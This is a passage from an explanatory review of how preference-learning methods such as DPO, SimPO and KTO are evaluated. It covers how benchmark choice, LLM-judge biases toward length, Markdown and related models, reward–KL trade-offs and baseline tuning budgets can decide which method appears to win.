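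The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated error. They put the square root of the number of test items into the error formula, instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. This makes the errors much larger than usual. A test with 1,000 questions and scores near 90% counts as highly saturated when five models are spread over 4.5 points, although the ordinary formula would make any gap above about 2.6 points significant. When they used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same saturation category.

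Saturation can be a good reason to drop a test, and it is a sign of progress if models have truly mastered the task. But it also makes missing results hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores for MMLU or for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models have almost no room to improve on these tests, which may explain the missing scores, but developers can also leave out a test because it is expensive to run or because the result would look bad.

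Papers on preference learning usually train much smaller models, for which a test may still be informative long after the best models have saturated it. On GSM8K, for example, the nine methods score between 22.7% and 50.0% with the raw Llama 3, so saturation would be a poor reason to leave it out.

### Abilities left untested

Leaving out a test matters especially in preference learning because a chatbot uses the same parameters for conversation and arithmetic, so training that improves one can damage the other. By contrast, a forecasting method fitted separately to each dataset can fail on one without affecting the others.

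The chat version of Llama 3 in the SimPO paper is a striking case. It solved 68.7% of the GSM8K problems before preference training. The three methods with the highest length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 afterwards had the three lowest scores on GSM8K:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| R-DPO (DPO with a penalty for length) | 41.1% | 43.9% |
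| DPO | 40.3% | 49.8% |
| CPO | 28.9% | 67.4% |

On chat benchmarks alone, R-DPO would look like a clear success and CPO like a near failure. Part of the drop in mathematics may come from the test itself, because Meng and colleagues mention that the prompt format in these evaluations may not have matched the one used in training. But a mismatch would affect all methods trained from the same model, and CPO's score hardly dropped.

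Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO, using many combinations of learning rate and β, and ranked the combinations on eleven tests. The rankings from the four chat tests largely agreed, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. Among the other seven tests, which cover subjects such as science, mathematics and truthfulness, the average correlations were between −0.10 and 0.27. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for the non-chat tests was five times the best one for chat, a difference that adding more chat tests would not have revealed.

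Mahadik and colleagues caution that low agreement between the seven tests is partly expected, because they chose the tests to cover different abilities. They also ranked settings of one method, not different methods. Still, because the chat tests agree with each other, wins on several of them are not independent evidence. One mathematics test may not represent mathematics as a whole. Li found that SimPO came last on GSM8K but second on MATH.

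### Averages with hidden weights

Tests with equal weights in an average can have very unequal influence on the ranking. On the raw Llama 3, the nine methods differ by 1 point on MMLU and by 27 points on GSM8K, so GSM8K largely determines which method has the highest average. SimPO comes eighth of nine on the average of the six appendix tests, with 63.4%. Without GSM8K, its average is 69.8% and it comes first. On the chat version of Llama 3, leaving out GSM8K moves R-DPO from last place to first.

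One alternative is to rank the methods on each test and average the ranks, which puts SimPO joint third on the raw Llama 3. Another is to standardise the scores, as Mahadik and colleagues did, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation so that every test has the same spread. Both approaches prevent one test from dominating, but they also give small differences more influence. A lead of a few tenths of a point on MMLU, which may be only noise, can then count as much as a lead of several points on GSM8K.

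Suppose an author combines a chat score and a mathematics score, with weight w on chat and 1 − w on mathematics. Method A has a lead of a points in chat and method B a lead of b points in mathematics. A wins overall if

$$w\,a > (1-w)\,b, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad w > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

On the raw Mistral model, SimPO leads KTO by 8.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and KTO leads SimPO by 16.3 points on GSM8K. SimPO therefore wins a weighted average of the two scores if chat has a weight above 16.3/24.7, or 66%. A plain average also weights the tasks, by the number of tests of each kind. With two chat benchmarks like AlpacaEval 2 for every mathematics test, the two methods would come out almost level, and with three, SimPO would win.

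Averaging scores can also favour a model that does fairly well on every task over one that excels at only a few. Dehghani and colleagues re-examined Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs. The model BigBird had the best average over five tasks without coming first on any of them. In two of the four cases they list, leaving out a single task put a different model first.

The choice of test prompts can change the winner even in a study designed to be broad. Janiak and colleagues calculated how much each method's scores dropped, averaged over the qualities they measured, when the prompts came from a new collection. With the randomness of the responses set high, PPO's scores dropped least on the first new collection, DPO's on the second and KTO's on the third. They conclude that no method is best at everything and that the choice should depend on the application. This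 is more useful than naming an overall winner, which would depend on how the results were weighted.

### Suites taken over from an earlier paper

Many authors reuse the tests from the last successful paper instead of choosing each one themselves, partly because reviewers ask for those tests. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models and found that all had used GLUE.

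Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their settings to make comparisons fairer. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), which proposes another training method, follows those settings closely. It uses UltraFeedback for training and AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench as its main tests. Most of its baselines are models that the SimPO team had released.

A shared benchmark suite makes results from different papers easier to compare and gives authors less freedom to choose tests that suit their own method. Research on recommender systems has no shared suite. According to Dehghani and colleagues, authors there prepare the same datasets in different ways and report different metrics, and their results sometimes contradict each other.

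But authors who use a shared suite also inherit its creators' choices, which can favour some methods even if no author picks tests selectively. If later authors copy only the chat benchmarks in SimPO's main table, they will keep developing methods that do well in chat, and a method whose strength is preserving mathematical ability will look like a failure.

### When a specialised test is fair

Authors can reasonably test a method only on the task it was made for. Nobody expects a method for writing personalised reviews to improve mathematics, and requiring every method to win on every task would rule out specialised ones. In a checklist for reviewers, Dehghani and colleagues similarly ask whether those who criticise a method for doing badly on some tasks have explained why those tasks matter.

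The defence works if the claim covers only what was tested. The published scores support the claim that SimPO produces better chat responses than DPO, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, in four set-ups with small models, and this is a useful result. A claim that SimPO is better than DPO in general would need much broader evidence.

A specialised test can show that a method improves one skill but not whether it harms others. Someone who uses a preference-trained model for chat will probably also ask it to add up a bill or explain a calculation. For that user, a gain of 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 may not make up for a loss of 18 points on GSM8K, but they can judge this only if the paper reports both results.

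## How the judge and the metric can decide the winner

Even with the tests and the responses fixed, the winner can depend on the judge model and on how its verdicts are converted into a score. The same judge normally scores every method in a table, but it can still favour one of them. For example, if the judge tends to rate longer answers higher and only one method lengthens answers, that method has an advantage.

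### From two responses to a win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure behind AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both opponent and judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the tested model's response and a stored one from the opponent, in random order, and outputs a probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, so a model as good as the opponent scores 50%.

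Two methods in the same table are therefore never compared directly. Their ranking depends on how each does against the opponent, and a different opponent could change it. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) varied the parts of Arena-Hard, which works similarly, and found that the choice of opponent and the judge's instructions mattered most.

Some weaknesses of judges do little harm to a comparison. Many judges favour the response in one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found position biases of 0.2 to 19 percentage points, but randomising or swapping the order of responses stops this from favouring one method. Judges also differ in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models mark answers as right or wrong. Detailed instructions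 lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, while accuracy rarely changed. Such differences make scores from different papers hard to compare, but a strict judge and a lenient one can still rank methods the same way.

Random inconsistency also seems manageable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times with their randomness set to zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls, and the main judge's overall ranking stayed the same. A systematic bias toward a feature that one method produces more often is a bigger problem, because it doesn't average out.

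### The preference for long answers

Dubois and colleagues showed how much length affects win rates by changing only the instructions to the tested model. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they asked what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They first fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

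$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The first term, θ, is the tested model's general strength against the opponent. In the second term, Δ is the length of the tested model's response minus the length of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out towards 1 and −1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The parameter φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The third term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, γ_x, which is estimated once from all models on the leaderboard, and ψ is how much the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. As before, σ turns the sum into a probability.

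The second step sets the length term to zero for every prompt and keeps the other two terms. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting probabilities.

This example compares two invented methods and leaves out the prompt term. Method A's responses are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, while Method B's are the same length as the opponent's. Length has the same influence on both methods (φ = 1).

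| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength θ | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Length term | tanh(1) = 0.76 | 0 |
| Raw win rate | σ(−0.14) = 46.5% | σ(−0.6) = 35.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | σ(−0.9) = 28.9% | σ(−0.6) = 35.4% |

With the same responses and verdicts, A wins by 11 points on the raw score but loses by 6.5 on the controlled score.

On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a version of Mistral trained with KTO had a raw win rate of 33.2%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its responses averaged 2,521 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude. After correcting for length, Claude had 40.4% and the KTO model 29.7%. The models that fell furthest in rank were mostly open models that had been through preference training, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for the benchmark.

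The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Over 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). Papers on new losses, such as *RainbowPO* (2024), soon adopted the controlled score. But the 38 models range from very weak to very strong, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the score can correctly order nine versions of one model that differ only in their training loss.

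### What length control leaves in

The effect of verbosity shrinks but doesn't disappear. The table shows win rates when Dubois and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
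| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The length correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, an instruction to write more still adds about 12 points, far more than SimPO's lead of 3.6 to 4.8 points over its best baseline. Some of this gain may be deserved, since very short answers can leave out useful things. The regression doesn't separate useful length from padding, so it removes the effect of both.

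A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction attributed the losses to length and raised the rate to 25.9%. The published version limits how much of the result can be attributed to length and gives 12.2%.

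Dubois and colleagues did not try to correct other biases, such as a preference for lists, though they note that more terms could be added to the regression. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post, a developer of several PPO models reports that the models scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy".

### Style and format

Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to grade responses overall and on five criteria. The overall grade had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style drives the overall grade, because a judge that copied its overall impression into the style grade would produce the same pattern.

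Their second experiment is more convincing. They degraded one DPO-trained model's responses in one way at a time and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A single false fact is easier to overlook than sarcasm throughout, and the judge here was GPT-4o mini, a small model. Norman and colleagues also tested judges on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. GPT-4o mini picked the correct response 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, did so 96% of the time. A stronger judge would probably have penalized the false facts more.

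Feuer and colleagues also compared three Llama 3 models before and after DPO. One, Magpie, rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard. Its average on world-knowledge tests fell from 23.6% to 21.8%, while its safety score rose from 43.9% to 48.9%. The other two models gained 4.6 and 8.1 points on Arena-Hard, lost one to two points on world knowledge and hardly changed on safety. The higher judge scores could reflect real improvements in conversation that the other tests don't cover, but they aren't evidence of better knowledge.

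Later studies isolate one feature at a time. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. A second set paired ordinary answers with versions padded to almost three times the length.

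| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Readability doesn't seem to explain the judges' preference for Markdown. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If a new loss makes a model produce more headings and bullet points, the model could therefore win by a large margin under a Gemini judge and by almost nothing under GPT-4o.

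Norman and colleagues' results seem to contradict the second column. For all 21 of their judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between extra length and the verdict was below 0.011. However, they used existing MT-Bench answers, which differ in quality as well as length, whereas Soumik held the content constant. Soumik tested only 50 pairs, but that test is closer to what happens when a training method pads answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that judges differ, and three of its four had a length bias. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) changed the presentation of research ideas while keeping their substance, and also found that style biased the judges.

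A judge that ignores such surface changes may still miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and gave them to seven judges. The judges kept their verdict about 95% of the time when an edit changed only the form. But when a small edit made a claim go further than its evidence, which should have changed the verdict, they changed it only 32% of the time. A judge that looks reliable could therefore fail to penalize a method that makes a model sound more certain than it should.

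### When the judge also shaped the training data

Judges may also favour models related to themselves. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare responses from all four. They tested whether a family's responses did better with the related judge than with the other three, because a judge could prefer its own family's responses simply because they are better. Responses scored 6.7 points higher on average with the related judge, a difference larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval 2 top ten.

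The text was also more predictable to the related judge, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect. Other evidence is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models make selections instead of writing text, and judges that weren't told whose selection they were scoring showed no preference for their own. This fits the idea that much of the bias comes from a familiar writing style.

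In preference-learning papers, the tested models are often versions of Llama or Mistral, while the judge belongs to the GPT-4 family. The tested models can still learn the judge's preferences from their training data. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge on AlpacaEval 2. If GPT-4 rates a certain tone higher for reasons unrelated to quality, a model trained on those ratings learns that tone, and a related judge then gives it higher scores.

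In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each teacher's answers. They then compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with the two students' teachers as judges. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If two equally good students each win 60% with their own teacher and 40% with the other, the score is 10/50, or 20%.

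With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave a similar pattern. Leakage is therefore common but depends on the pair of judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied the relationship and the training method:

| Source of the training data | Training | Leakage score |
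|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | SFT on its answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | SFT | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | SFT | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative | SFT | 2.8% |
| The judge itself | DPO on its choices between responses | 5.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to preference learning. If two models are equally good, 5.2% means that a model wins 52.6% of comparisons with the judge that labelled its training pairs and 47.4% with the other judge. This effect is much smaller than when the model imitates the judge's writing, but published leads are often no bigger.

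Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' responses, though a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a version of the experiment with newer models, rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

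Li, Sun and colleagues compared sources of data, not losses. If the judge also labelled the training pairs and all methods in a table train on them, all their scores rise. The method that follows the labels most closely probably gains most, so part of its win would be closer agreement with the labeller. The advantage is more one-sided if only the new method trains on the judge's labels and the baselines are older models trained on other data. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) avoids the direct overlap by training and tuning a ranking system with one judge and testing it with another.

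### Reward and distance from the reference model

The training signal and the metric overlap completely when authors report the score of the same reward model they trained against. That score shows how well a method optimises its objective only if readers also know how far the model moved from the reference model. Researchers can usually get a higher reward from the same method by lowering β and letting the model drift further, but the model may then lose some of the reference model's abilities or exploit the reward model's mistakes.

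Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest reward possible at each distance. The starting point is the formula for the best model, π\*, from which DPO also comes. With Z for the rescaling term, it becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The average of the left side over responses from π\* is the KL divergence of π\* from the reference model. The average over responses from the reference model is minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Subtracting one average from the other cancels Z:

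$$\text{reward gain} = \beta\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

Researchers can find this limit without training the best model, π\*. They can draw about a thousand responses per prompt from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and calculate the reward and KL divergence that π\* would have. Repeating this for many values of β gives a curve of reward against KL divergence.

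If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the curve is √(2 × KL), so the limit is 2 at a KL divergence of 2 and 4 at a KL divergence of 8. If method A gains 1.8 at a KL divergence of 2 and method B gains 2.4 at a KL divergence of 8, B has the higher reward, but A achieves 90% of the possible gain and B only 60%. Researchers have to plot several points for each method to find out which is better at the same KL divergence.

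Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for safe replies to harmful prompts from BeaverTails, using a seven-billion-parameter model, and for TL;DR summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model. They tested PPO, DPO, GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores several responses to a prompt against each other) and best-of-N, which involves no training and returns the response with the highest reward out of N. They tried 13 to 18 settings for each trained method on each task and plotted reward against KL divergence for every run. The table gives the highest gain within the range of distances studied.

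| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N stays close to the limit at every distance, but at the largest distance it needs almost 10,000 responses per prompt. The three trained methods stay well below the limit. A single run could be misleading, since PPO's gain on BeaverTails ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across the settings in the full sweep.

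The comparison may put DPO at a disadvantage. PPO, GRPO and best-of-N all use the reward model whose scores are plotted on the vertical axis, while DPO learns from preference pairs. DPO's best run on each task also used values of both β and the learning rate at the edge of the ranges tried, so a wider search might have found a better run.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO with five seeds each and measured the area under each reward–KL curve. On BeaverTails, the areas were 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO and 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. PPO also had the larger area with every seed on TL;DR. Yet GRPO had the higher maximum gain on both tasks. One possible reason is that the area grows with the KL distance a run covers, which would favour a method that drifts further. The full plot is more informative than either number, because the choice of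 which number to report can decide the winner.

### Human votes and checkable answers

Human evaluation removes the direct link between an AI labeller and an AI judge and measures people's preferences directly, but length and presentation still influence those preferences. AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because the people in its data had similar biases. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors that see only the surface form of two responses can reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Voters may still have considered the content, since good answers may also look different from bad ones, but a judge's agreement with these votes is weak evidence that it understands the content.

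People also disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two annotators with graduate-level training in the field, who agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs. Even a careful human evaluation therefore needs many comparisons to confirm a small lead, so repeating it for every baseline is expensive.

When answers can be checked, a fluent but wrong solution gets no credit, and the judge's preferences and its relation to the labeller no longer matter. The scoring software still has to find the answer in the response, so a method can lose points through formatting alone. These tests also don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on several benchmarks and found that HELM, a large collection of tests with reference answers, correlated at 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking but at only 0.40 with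 Arena-Hard's ranking.

The choice of judge can depend on which test is used to compare the candidates. In Norman and colleagues' comparison of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth for agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench but twentieth for recognising correct answers on JudgeBench.

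## How baselines are tuned and where their scores come from

Even with well-chosen tests and a reliable judge, a new method can win because its authors trained the baselines badly. Authors either train a baseline themselves and decide how long to search for good settings, or copy a score from someone else's work, in which case the score depends on that team's search.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO", object that papers on new methods often compare the new method's best result across many settings with a baseline run on one fixed set of defaults. Few researchers would defend this practice, but it is much harder to say how the baseline should be tuned instead.

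### What equal treatment could mean

The most obvious rule, giving every method the same settings, can make a comparison unfair because the same value can have very different effects in two losses. DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the tokens in a response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average. For a response of 500 tokens, β = 10 with averaging therefore has about the same effect as β = 0.02 without it. *RainbowPO*, which combines parts of several DPO variants in one loss, found that the best β was 0.01 for DPO and 10 for SimPO, and that the best learning rates were 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 10⁻⁶ for SimPO. A shared learning rate would therefore have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

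When authors give a baseline the same settings as their own method, they usually use the ones chosen for their method. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to DPO's loss so that the model also learns from its own new responses. The term has weight λ, and setting λ = 0 gives plain DPO. Plain DPO wins 83.1% of comparisons with the SFT model when the other settings are those chosen for Ultra-DPO, and 84.3% when they are tuned for DPO. Ultra-DPO wins 87.8%, so it leads the first DPO score by 4.7 points and the second by 3.5. The difference between the two DPO scores is small enough to be chance, but one would expect DPO to score higher with settings tuned for it.

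Another rule is to give every method the same number of trials, each with its own settings. But a trial can take far more compute for one method than for another. In He and colleagues' experiments, training took 18.7 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for DPO, 27.9 for Ultra-DPO and 45.6 for PPO, which also needed 12.5 for its reward model. The compute for 24 runs of DPO is enough for 16 runs of Ultra-DPO, or for one reward model and nine runs of PPO. Equal compute would give PPO the fewest trials, although it has more settings to tune than DPO.

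Authors can also try to compare each method at its best. This is sensible for a company that will tune a method for months, but no search can prove that it has found the best settings. The result is of little use to someone who can do only three training runs, because the method that will probably do best after three tries may not be the one with the best score when fully tuned.

### How the winner changes with the search budget

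Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a way to report this in *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper about language processing in general. Suppose a team has trained N models with settings drawn at random from a search range and has sorted their scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. The expected best score after n random trials is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

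The term (i/N)ⁿ is the probability that none of the n trials scores above v_i. Subtracting the same probability for the next lower score leaves the probability that v_i is the best of the n. The team can calculate the whole curve from runs it already has. When Dodge and colleagues applied it to recent comparisons, they found several whose conclusions would have changed with more or less computation.

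In an invented example, half of all settings for method A give a win rate of 34% and the other half give 30%. Method B is harder to tune, because only one setting in ten gives 40% and the rest give 28%. After n settings are tried at random, the expected best win rate, in percent, is 34 − 4 × 0.5ⁿ for A and 40 − 12 × 0.9ⁿ for B.

| Number of trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 29.2% |
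| 2 | 33.0% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| 16 | 34.0% | 37.8% |

Method A scores higher than method B when each gets up to six tuning trials, and B scores higher from the seventh trial on. If A's inventors run eight trials of A and one of B, they will report an average lead of 4.8 points for A. With 16 trials each, B would lead by 3.8 points.

These curves depend on the range the settings are drawn from. If someone has already narrowed A's range to good values, A looks easy to tune only because the earlier search isn't counted.

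### Extra settings and larger grids

Many new losses have a setting that DPO lacks, such as SimPO's margin γ. A grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting, so each additional setting multiplies the number of trials. The table shows the grids that He and colleagues list and the results on the Anthropic dialogue data, where GPT-5.2 compared each method's responses with those of the SFT model.

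| Method | Combinations in the grid | Learning rates, in units of 10⁻⁷ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-DPO | 100 | 0.5 to 10 | 87.8% |
| SimPO | 120 | 1 to 30 | 83.0% |
| DPO | 24 | 5 to 50 | 84.3% |
| IPO | 20 | 5 to 50 | 84.5% |
| PPO | 15 | 5 to 30 | 80.9% |

He et al. report the ranges but not the number of runs, so they may have skipped many combinations. If they ran every combination, Ultra-DPO got about four times as many runs as DPO and, because its runs are longer, about six times the compute.

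Luck from the larger number of tries can't explain much of Ultra-DPO's lead. If all settings were equally good, the highest of 100 results would exceed the average by 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.95 for the highest of 24. A win rate near 84% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the extra tries would account for roughly 0.7 points of the 3.5-point lead. SimPO had the largest grid and still finished behind DPO.

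The learning rates are a more serious concern. The lowest rate tried for DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the best rate for DPO in *RainbowPO* was 3 × 10⁻⁷. *RainbowPO* used a different model and different data, so this doesn't prove that He and colleagues missed DPO's best setting. But they tried rates for their own method down to a tenth of DPO's lowest. If DPO's best run used the lowest rate in its range, a lower one might have improved it.

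The grid of 100 also leaves out λ, which He and colleagues set to 0.03 in all experiments. On the dialogue data, they report a win rate of 83.9% with λ at 0.01, which is no better than tuned DPO. At 0.05 the win rate rises to 86.9% but falls to 54.9% by the end of training, and at 0.1 it ends at 2.2%. A user who had to find λ without their advice would need more trials than the grid includes.

An extra setting can also make it almost impossible for the new method to lose. Ultra-DPO with λ = 0 is DPO. *RainbowPO* has a setting α that gives SimPO's loss at 0 and DPO with length averaging at 1, when its other additions are off. If authors include these values in the search and choose the best one by test score, the new method will at least tie with those baselines. It will usually score slightly higher, because another value in the search will have done better by chance. Such a win is convincing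 only if it is clearly larger than the noise.

### DPO and SimPO across a whole grid

Ahrabian and colleagues wanted to know which method a user with a limited budget should choose. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness from the SafeRLHF dataset, and tested it on prompts from a different source, the Anthropic data. A small reward model that was not used in training scored the responses.

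One study compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by response length as SimPO does but keeps the reference model. It tested all three with the same learning rates and with either one or three epochs (passes through the data). For each pairing of learning rate and epoch count, it tried five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks on a cluster of 256 GPUs, which helps explain why so few papers include such a comparison.

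At their best settings, the three methods were close. The table gives DPO's results and the relative change for the other two.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Wins against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |
| Response length, in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |

When the reward model compared the best SimPO and DPO models response by response, SimPO won 51.12% of the time and DPO 47.51%, with the rest tied. The search for the best SimPO model covered almost five times as many combinations of settings, which could explain part of this small lead.

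The methods differed more away from their best settings. DPO's results dropped sharply from its best run to its 75th-percentile run, while SimPO's and LN-DPO's did not. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. DPO tended to score higher with a smaller β, but its results also varied more. Someone who picks settings almost at random will therefore probably do better with SimPO, even though a thorough search would show little difference between the methods. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point, with β between 1 and 1.5 and γ around 1.2.

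Part of DPO's apparent sensitivity may come from the grid, because a wider range includes more bad settings. The β values for DPO span a factor of 50, while those for SimPO span a factor of 2.5 around values that had already worked in the SimPO paper. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened the ranges until the results levelled off or became very erratic, which partly answers this objection. But β means different things in the two methods, so it is hard to say what equally wide ranges would be.

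The researchers who ran this study proposed LN-DPO themselves, so they had a stake in the outcome too. They reported that LN-DPO came second on most measures, so they probably didn't tilt the comparison against SimPO. But a weak DPO baseline helps their case, because they present LN-DPO as a more stable version of DPO. The study also covers only one model, one pair of datasets and one reward model, and it takes so many resources to run that it may be a while before anyone repeats it on others.

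### One epoch or three

Authors often fix the length of training for all methods, and *RainbowPO* shows how much this can matter. Its experiments use the chat version of Llama 3, with AlpacaEval 2 as the benchmark. The table gives length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Method | One epoch | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.95% | 43.65% |
| SimPO | 47.96% | 48.40% |
| RainbowPO | 48.08% | 51.66% |

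SimPO leads DPO by 10 points after one epoch but by less than 5 after three. Meng and colleagues had also noticed that SimPO gains little from further epochs. A convention of training every method for one epoch therefore favours SimPO over DPO.

For the three-epoch comparison, the researchers also adjusted the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value, and this may explain part of DPO's improvement. With the earlier warm-up, DPO scored 41.88% after three epochs. If the one-epoch run also used the earlier warm-up, the extra epochs added about 3.9 points and the new warm-up about 1.8. Giving the baselines the improved warm-up was good practice, since the new method benefited from it too.

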